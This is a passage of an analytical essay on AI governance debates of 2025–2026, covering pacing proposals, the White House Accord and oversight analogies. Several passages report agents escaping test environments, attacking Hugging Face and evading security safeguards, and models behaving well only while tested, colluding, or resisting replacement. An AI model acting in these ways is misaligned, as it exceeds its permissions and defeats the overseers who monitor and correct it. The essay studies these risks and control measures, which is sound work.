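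They reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are requiring a license to build it and banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so they expect enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Nonproliferation would also leave many applications relying on a few models with the same weaknesses. Computer worms could spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

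The two returned to this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bombs require enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

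These criteria fit misuse better than loss of control. When a criminal misuses a model, a restriction on its developer falls on someone other than the criminal, but a developer whose own system escapes is directly responsible. A treaty against superintelligence would act on anticipated harm, but it would not bypass normal government if legislatures ratified it in the usual way.

The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares the risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison is fair, but astronomers knew which measurements they needed and had years to make them, while nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI system more capable than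 any that exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some resilience measures, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is especially difficult with open models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### LeCun on goals as design choices

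Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the danger more bluntly. He argues that people choose an AI system's objectives and guardrails, just as they choose the rest of its design. His 2022 proposal for a system that plans ahead includes a component that scores predicted outcomes, part of which training cannot change. A designer could use that part to penalize harm to people.

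A fixed penalty for harm would address one of the worries about training, because training could not change the penalty. But the penalty can only be applied to harm that the rest of the system predicts. If the system has learned a poor representation of harm, it may predict none where there is a lot, and the penalty will not apply.

LeCun has also defended today's models. The Korean article *AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026) reports that, in Seoul in October 2026, he opposed slowing development. He said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a system with superhuman powers will not suddenly appear. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about fine-tuning and call training models to refuse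 misuse "extremely brittle". The comparison with jets also overlooks the fact that some AI models can tell when they are being tested, while an aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the year's incidents "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He may be right about the test environments, but OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack another company. If the agents did what they were asked, OpenAI asked for the wrong thing, a problem Wiener worried about in 1960.

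In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that the AI field as a whole can choose what to build. They argue that nothing in AI forces developers to aim at automating all human work, and that developers could put more effort into systems that work with people. This is a reason to think broad, autonomous agents are avoidable, but it doesn't make the ones companies are building any safer.

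### Boards, patients and more able experts

People already direct others who are much better at the work than they are. A board of directors oversees engineers whose designs it can't check, and patients let surgeons operate on them.

Capability and power are distinct in everyday life. Surgical patients have very little control under anesthetic, when they cannot know what the surgeon is doing, judge it, correct it or stop it. They can choose a surgeon beforehand and sue afterwards, but during the operation they depend on the other staff in the room, the hospital that checked the surgeon's credentials, and the body that can revoke the surgeon's license. A board can likewise dismiss a chief engineer who is cleverer than all its members, because the bank, the security guards and the courts will follow the board's instructions.

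Such arrangements rely on rival experts, reputation, law, and mistakes that emerge slowly enough for someone to intervene. They sometimes fail even with all of these. Satyam, an Indian software company, had independent directors and a global audit firm, yet its chairman confessed in 2009 to falsifying its accounts. Mishra and Gupta (2026) conclude in *Three Lines of Defence* that companies like this had controls, but that the people who were supposed to watch one another were not really talking to each other.

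A second surgeon's opinion is useful because the two surgeons make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss it about 5% of the time, and adding thirty more reviewers would hardly help. Copies of one AI model share nearly everything, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Collusion may also be easier for copies of a model, which start with the same inclinations, than for human experts, who have to recruit colleagues with interests of their own to deceive a board. The condition that reviewers be independent therefore holds only weakly for AI, which is a reason to want several independent developers, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

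Reputation is partly information about past performance, and AI systems can supply more of it than people can. A surgeon may do a few thousand operations in a career, but a widely used model can build up a longer record in a day, and each copy's record is evidence about the others. That record is less informative about a new version, or about situations where the stakes are higher than before. Reputation also gives surgeons an incentive to perform well, because they fear losing their careers. An AI system would respond to that threat only if it cared about its own future, which would also give it a reason to resist being replaced.

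Law has a similar limitation. A court can fine a surgeon or imprison an engineer, but it can only punish the company behind an AI system. That may well make the company more careful, but it does not deter the system itself.

Overseers need time to correct mistakes, and this is the condition that AI most clearly breaks. A board that meets every few months can usually replace a bad manager before the company fails, but even ordinary software can already act too fast for that kind of oversight. *The origins of an incident* (McCallum, 2023) describes how Knight Capital, once the largest trader in US equities, installed new trading code in 2012 but missed one of its servers, which kept running old code. The resulting trades cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

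A circuit breaker would probably have saved Knight, because a computer can add up losses instantly and stop trading at a limit. Engineers can build similar protection wherever they know in advance what to measure. They have no such measure for an AI system that writes subtly bad research or gives a chief executive slanted advice. Slanted advice may become important because, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most or all big company decisions. Chief executives who did so would have little control over the AI, more like the patient under anesthetic than the board.

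### What changed in 2026

In September 2026, after agents had broken out of test environments and Amodei had called for slowing down, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged three mistakes. They wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a system, and had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

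In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for software flaws tended to favor defenders, and that restricting such capabilities would be counterproductive unless this balance changed. In 2026 they considered it plausible that better agents would change that balance, and thought there was enough evidence to justify urgent action. They still prefer strengthening defenders, but by their own earlier reasoning, their case against restriction is now weaker.

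Kapoor and Narayanan also describe control differently now. In the 2025 essay, they said that keeping control required no technical breakthroughs. They now say that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need new research, usable tools and changes inside companies. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if people make these investments. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

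The core of their position has not changed. They expect more from extra investment in control than in alignment, and they want to deal with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than treat every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They also think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually, since the agents were bad at hiding their traces and people noticed them while they were still far from causing serious harm. This is some evidence that warnings come before disasters. But people only learn about the agents they catch, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether any agent has hidden its traces well.

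Narayanan (2026) had already said in July, in the machine learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought automated AI research was more likely to increase gradually than to leap suddenly. We can't learn much from past technologies about which will happen, because neither electricity nor the internet did the research that produced its successor.

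## The proposal that developers slow down together

People who want to pace AI development take a position somewhere between MIRI's and Narayanan and Kapoor's. They think developers can learn to control systems more capable than today's, but need more time than competition allows. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals who keep building the same systems, perhaps with less care. If every company slows down by the same amount, each gains time without falling behind the others.

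Pachocki describes this pressure from inside OpenAI. The company steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't make greatly accelerating AI research the right choice for the research community as a whole. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked OpenAI's chief executive for this concern: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Advocates of a coordinated slowdown would answer that Altman can slow OpenAI but not its competitors.

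Whether a common limit helps depends on what the companies want most. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 8 if both slow down, 6 if only the other slows down, 4 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability $p$, then slowing down has an expected value of $8p$ and racing has an expected value of $6p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 2p$. Slowing down is better whenever $p$ is above 2/3, so this company needs only good reason to trust its rival to slow down too.

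If the payoff for racing alone is 10 instead of 6, each company would most like to race alone. Racing is then worth $4 + 6p$, which is more than $8p$ whatever the rival does. Such a company would still rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race, so it would sign an agreement, but it would break the agreement if it could do so undetected. Executives who call for pacing describe their companies as willing to slow down if they are confident their rivals will too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is true, so most of the proposals include some way of checking that companies comply.

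### Promises and pauses before 2026

OpenAI made an early promise of this sort in its charter, published in April 2018. It was concerned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to succeeding first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would end a race by having one company drop out, but it binds only OpenAI, which also judges whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help.

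In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. They proposed that developers use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. The leading developers kept training, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, four months after the letter was published.

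Amodei believes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little about more capable systems.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders raised the possibility of an agreement, backed by a new international organization, to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. They also thought that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

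Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a more detailed scheme later that year in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). The open letter had set a date for everyone to stop. Alaga and Schuett would have developers stop when a test finds something dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
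3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

For example, one company might find that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It would stop work on the model, and rivals with similar models would stop too. All of them would start again once their safeguards had passed a test. The scheme is coordinated because the rivals also stop. If they didn't, the company that tests most carefully would lose the most time, so each company would have a reason to test less carefully.

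Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a reluctant company pause. In the voluntary version, it is mainly public pressure. In a pausing agreement, developers commit to one another in advance. In a mutual auditing agreement, they all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models fails the audit. In the legal version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

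Under a scheme like this, no developer has to slow down until there is a specific reason to. But the scheme depends entirely on the tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may pass them all. It also doesn't cover the case that worried people in 2026, in which no single model fails but the whole field is moving too fast for anyone to check properly.

### A statement from inside the companies

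In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed in July. The number later rose to 1,386.

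Some of the employees who signed were founders or senior leaders, including Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders; Pachocki; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The signatories argued that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might then need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and nobody had the means to deliberately slow frontier development as a whole.

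The request is for tools to slow development rather than for a slowdown itself, which probably explains why so many people signed it. People who want to slow down immediately can sign it, and so can people who only want the option. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." But Dean Ball, another signatory, said in a remark reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, companies could keep accelerating for some time before the limit applied to them.

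Some signatories added conditions. Sutskever thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

### Safety bars and three steps

Pachocki went further in his essay of 6 September. Frontier developers already set their own rules for the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He wants these to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which a network of outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed.

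Under a safety bar, unlike a speed limit, a developer that solved its safety problems quickly could move ahead quickly, while one that had no solution would have to wait, for years if necessary. This gives companies a good reason to invest in safety research. How well this works depends on how high the bar is set, which Pachocki leaves open. He acknowledges one serious argument for speed, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he doesn't accept it as an excuse for recklessness.

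Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. Two things had persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on.

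His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination would need government support to be legal.
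3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step contains the actual slowdown, and its effect depends largely on what "unchecked" means. Amodei says that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Progress that passed the evaluators' check might therefore not count towards the limit at all, in which case the second step would amount to something like Pachocki's safety bar.

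A limit that slows every company equally keeps them in their current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed such a limit. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but companies further behind have less to gain from it.

### What the endorsements committed anyone to

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

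According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also endorsed the essay within hours. Google seems to have supported only the principle. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), published four days later, names just Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators. None of the companies had agreed to a limit, so Google DeepMind broke no promise when, in late November, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

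Altman also explained that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use) require significant resources. The slowdown is a side effect of doing safety work properly, so a company could sincerely support this kind of pacing and still go as fast as its safety work allowed.

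OpenAI had gone a little further a few days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that it wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

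By the middle of September, two companies had made the same public commitment to let evaluators in. The evaluators could report what they found, but they had no agreed limit to check against.

### Amodei's draft principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed limits that a legislature could enact. He had earlier, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The new essay outlines a US federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles:

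1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models and could block both their release and further internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
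4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

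The fourth principle is the most novel. When a company finishes training a better model today, it can use it the same day for code and experiments on the next one. The law Amodei proposes would forbid that for 60 to 90 days, compared with 14 under Anthropic's voluntary rule. Anthropic exempts safety and security work, so its safety researchers can use the new model before it is used to develop the next one.

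A waiting period also limits how often the loop can repeat. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Because training a frontier model does take a long time, the 14-day wait will rarely be what limits a company's pace. It may still be worthwhile as an experiment, because it should show how much research depends on having the newest model.

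But the rule has gaps. It limits the number of rounds but not how much each one achieves, and researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Someone also has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements that each fall below that threshold.

The exemption for safety work may be the largest gap in the proposal. Pachocki says that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was used to align early AI assistants and was also key to making them. If the newest model spends two weeks on research like that, it may well make its successors more capable.

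### What Anthropic and OpenAI did on their own

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it hasn't made satisfactory progress by January. The company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security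 issues in its own systems.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

These delays show that companies do sometimes slow down alone, so the basic argument for coordination is slightly too strong. But the delays lasted weeks, and the advocates of pacing want months or years. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

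Anthropic's pause looks less substantial next to its recent acceleration. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed for six weeks and then stops completely for six makes as much progress in those twelve weeks as it would have at the old speed. Anthropic has not stopped completely, since only pretraining is on hold. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not worried, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

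Amodei calls his theory of how voluntary steps spread the "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is more specific than the public pressure in Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version. But he concedes that it works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as to better practices, and its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

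### OpenAI's cap on the capability gap

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, later on 30 November. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

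OpenAI's proposed cap is stricter in principle than a waiting period, which lets the capability gap grow forever as long as it grows slowly. The cap would stop the gap from growing at each threshold until someone has shown that the safeguards work, even if that takes decades. Altman and Brockman accept this consequence, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. On this point they are close to the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, except that OpenAI would keep building up to the limit in the meantime.

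But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

### What would actually slow down

A developer could slow down at four points: training a model, using it for AI research, using it internally for anything else, and releasing it. Limits at these points have very different effects.

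A limit on release is the easiest to check because releases are public. It helps prevent misuse, which is why Anthropic's pause on releases depends on its misuse classifiers. It does much less to prevent loss of control. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and no rule about releases would have stopped them.

Limits on internal use would cover that case. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before internal use begins, but an assessment causes a delay only if someone can act on a bad result. He would let testers block releases and internal training, and his capability thresholds could block deployment. The law would have to specify whether "deployment" includes a model that a company uses only internally.

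The waiting period applies to automated research. It is the only 2026 proposal that includes a number, so it is the only one a company could clearly be caught breaking.

The 2023 letter set a fairly simple limit on training, at GPT-4, but did not define a way to measure whether a system was more powerful. Neither Pachocki nor Amodei names a maximum amount of computing power or model size. Amodei's thresholds are also hard to apply in practice, because a rule against training a model that reaches a certain capability requires developers to know how capable the model will be before they finish training it.

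Even supporters of pacing admit that it lacks a way to measure speed. One of them, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had "no idea" how to pace development or measure the speed limit, but thought that a pause raised roughly the same questions. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) calls the missing measure the obvious gap in Amodei's September proposal.

### A measure of the pace

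OpenAI has offered a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

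A perfect predictor would score 0. KIberblick reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. With natural logarithms, that gives a perplexity of $e^{0.99} \approx 2.7$, so the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Newer models score lower.

Developers could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they had demonstrated certain safeguards. They can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before the model is put to use, which would help with the difficulty of predicting capability. Perplexity also reflects gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss. A commenter from METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), notes that much of the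 recent acceleration seems to come from such gains. The commenter wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

Writing this score into an agreement would raise at least three problems. Companies would need a shared text that none of their models had seen, and OpenAI's source code is private. Different models divide text into different tokens, so their scores per token can't be compared without an adjustment. More seriously, the score describes a model after pretraining, and developers then train it further to reason, use tools and carry out long tasks. Pachocki thinks these later methods mostly harness intelligence the model already has. Even so, two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they break into computers, which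 matters more for control than how well they predict source code.

A perplexity score does not show at what point people stop being able to monitor a model. Someone would have to find that point by experiment and then choose the threshold.

The proposers' other answer to the charge of vagueness is that they have been open about it. The July signatories asked for help building tools because the tools do not exist, and Amodei calls his legislative principles an early outline. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This partly answers Downes, since most safety standards begin as principles and get numbers later. But a promise to slow down if rivals do is useful only if each company can tell whether the others have. At the beginning of December 2026, a company could have endorsed nearly all of these proposals without changing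 its plans for the following year.

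## The view that each developer should answer for its own systems

In a social media post on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful and need no agreement with their rivals. He did not endorse pacing even in principle. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as writing that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires. He added that each can take its own steps to do so.

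### Customers, courts and a delayed product

Zuckerberg mainly argues that companies have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models because customers won't want agents that are misaligned with them and ignore their requests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

He had taken this argument much further in Meta's 10 August essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, he defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than the values of the company that built it. He argues that people will not give an agent sensitive tasks unless they trust it, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinize such agents, companies "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

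Zuckerberg also expects these agents to keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they should lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading developers to keep the powerful models they train for themselves, because no other system could then check those models. Advocates of pacing see a delay before release as time to find faults, but Zuckerberg thinks it also concentrates power.

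His second argument is that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Meta itself agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

Zuckerberg's example of a company acting alone is Muse, Meta's AI agent, which can use a person's other apps to send emails and make payments. Meta launched it on 8 September, after a delay of several months that Zuckerberg attributes to work on safety and security. According to ABC News, he stressed that Meta had acted without first calling on its rivals to do the same. In *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Kanchwala lists two other steps he thinks companies can take by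 themselves: bringing in outside evaluators, as Meta's AI division does in several areas, and committing most of their computing power to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement.

The commitment on computing power offers less protection than it seems to, even on Zuckerberg's own figures. His August essay supposes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If such a system ran on a share $x$ of the world's computing power and everyone else's systems stayed as they were, it would outweigh all of them together once

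$$100x > 1 - x,$$

which is when $x$ is above 1/101, or about 1%. A company with a tenth of the world's computing power could devote 85% of it to customers and still pass that point with the rest.

Zuckerberg recognizes the danger, but he also writes that a company that puts no substantial computing power into self-improvement will "inherently fall behind". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that each company can choose a safe pace for itself. His essay also recommends that companies "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behavior. In late September he told NBC News that he saw no need for industrywide coordination, which is consistent with that recommendation only if he had seen no such sign by then.

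### Huang's case for speed

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many developers use to train their models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Huang, speaking at a Salesforce conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, said a company that notices a product isn't safe should pause and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Huang thinks this requires neither new laws nor an industrywide slowdown, and he calls the choice between speed and safety a false one.

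Speed and safety do often go together. A company that can test and ship a repair in a day is safer than one that needs a month. (Nvidia also sells more chips when developers hurry, so Huang is not a neutral judge of how often.)

Huang's rule and Pachocki's safety bar both require a company to stop when it knows that a model is unsafe. When nobody knows whether a model is safe, Huang's rule lets the company keep going until it notices a problem, while a safety bar makes it wait until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. The difference matters little for an app that crashes, because the company will soon notice, but it matters a great deal for a system that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over.

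### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, the people on both sides of this argument signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. They adopted Zuckerberg's starting point that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

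Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
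4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work on safety standards, and wrote that it might eventually make sense to put these steps into law. For now, the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), although the Accord, unlike most constitutions, has no court.

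The Accord covers training as well as release, which matters for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Its main weakness is the phrase "operating as intended", because each company decides what it intends. A company with weak controls would pass its audit if those controls worked as designed. The four layers also set no common pace, so two companies could both comply in full while one advanced twice as fast as the other.

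Independent directors and outside auditors don't guarantee much by themselves, since Satyam had both while its chairman was falsifying the accounts. Meta gives its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", so the directors hold their seats with his support.

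People who disagree about pacing could all welcome the Accord because it does not address their disagreement. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI knew about the danger, but those with the power to act on it did not act. This counts against leaving companies to police themselves, but a board committee might catch such a failure if safety staff reported to it directly.

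### Faults that customers can see

Zuckerberg's argument about customers works best for faults that the buyer notices and suffers from. Someone whose agent keeps booking the wrong flights will complain or change agents. Muse has already had several visible faults.

In October, Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats after researchers gained access to 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents, as Washenko reports in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026). In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described complaints that Meta employees had posted internally. Muse had told them about product orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. It reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service,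 although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to access notifications on Android phones.

Meta called these incidents isolated, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). They are at least correctable, because people could see that something was wrong within weeks of the launch, and a company can change a default setting.

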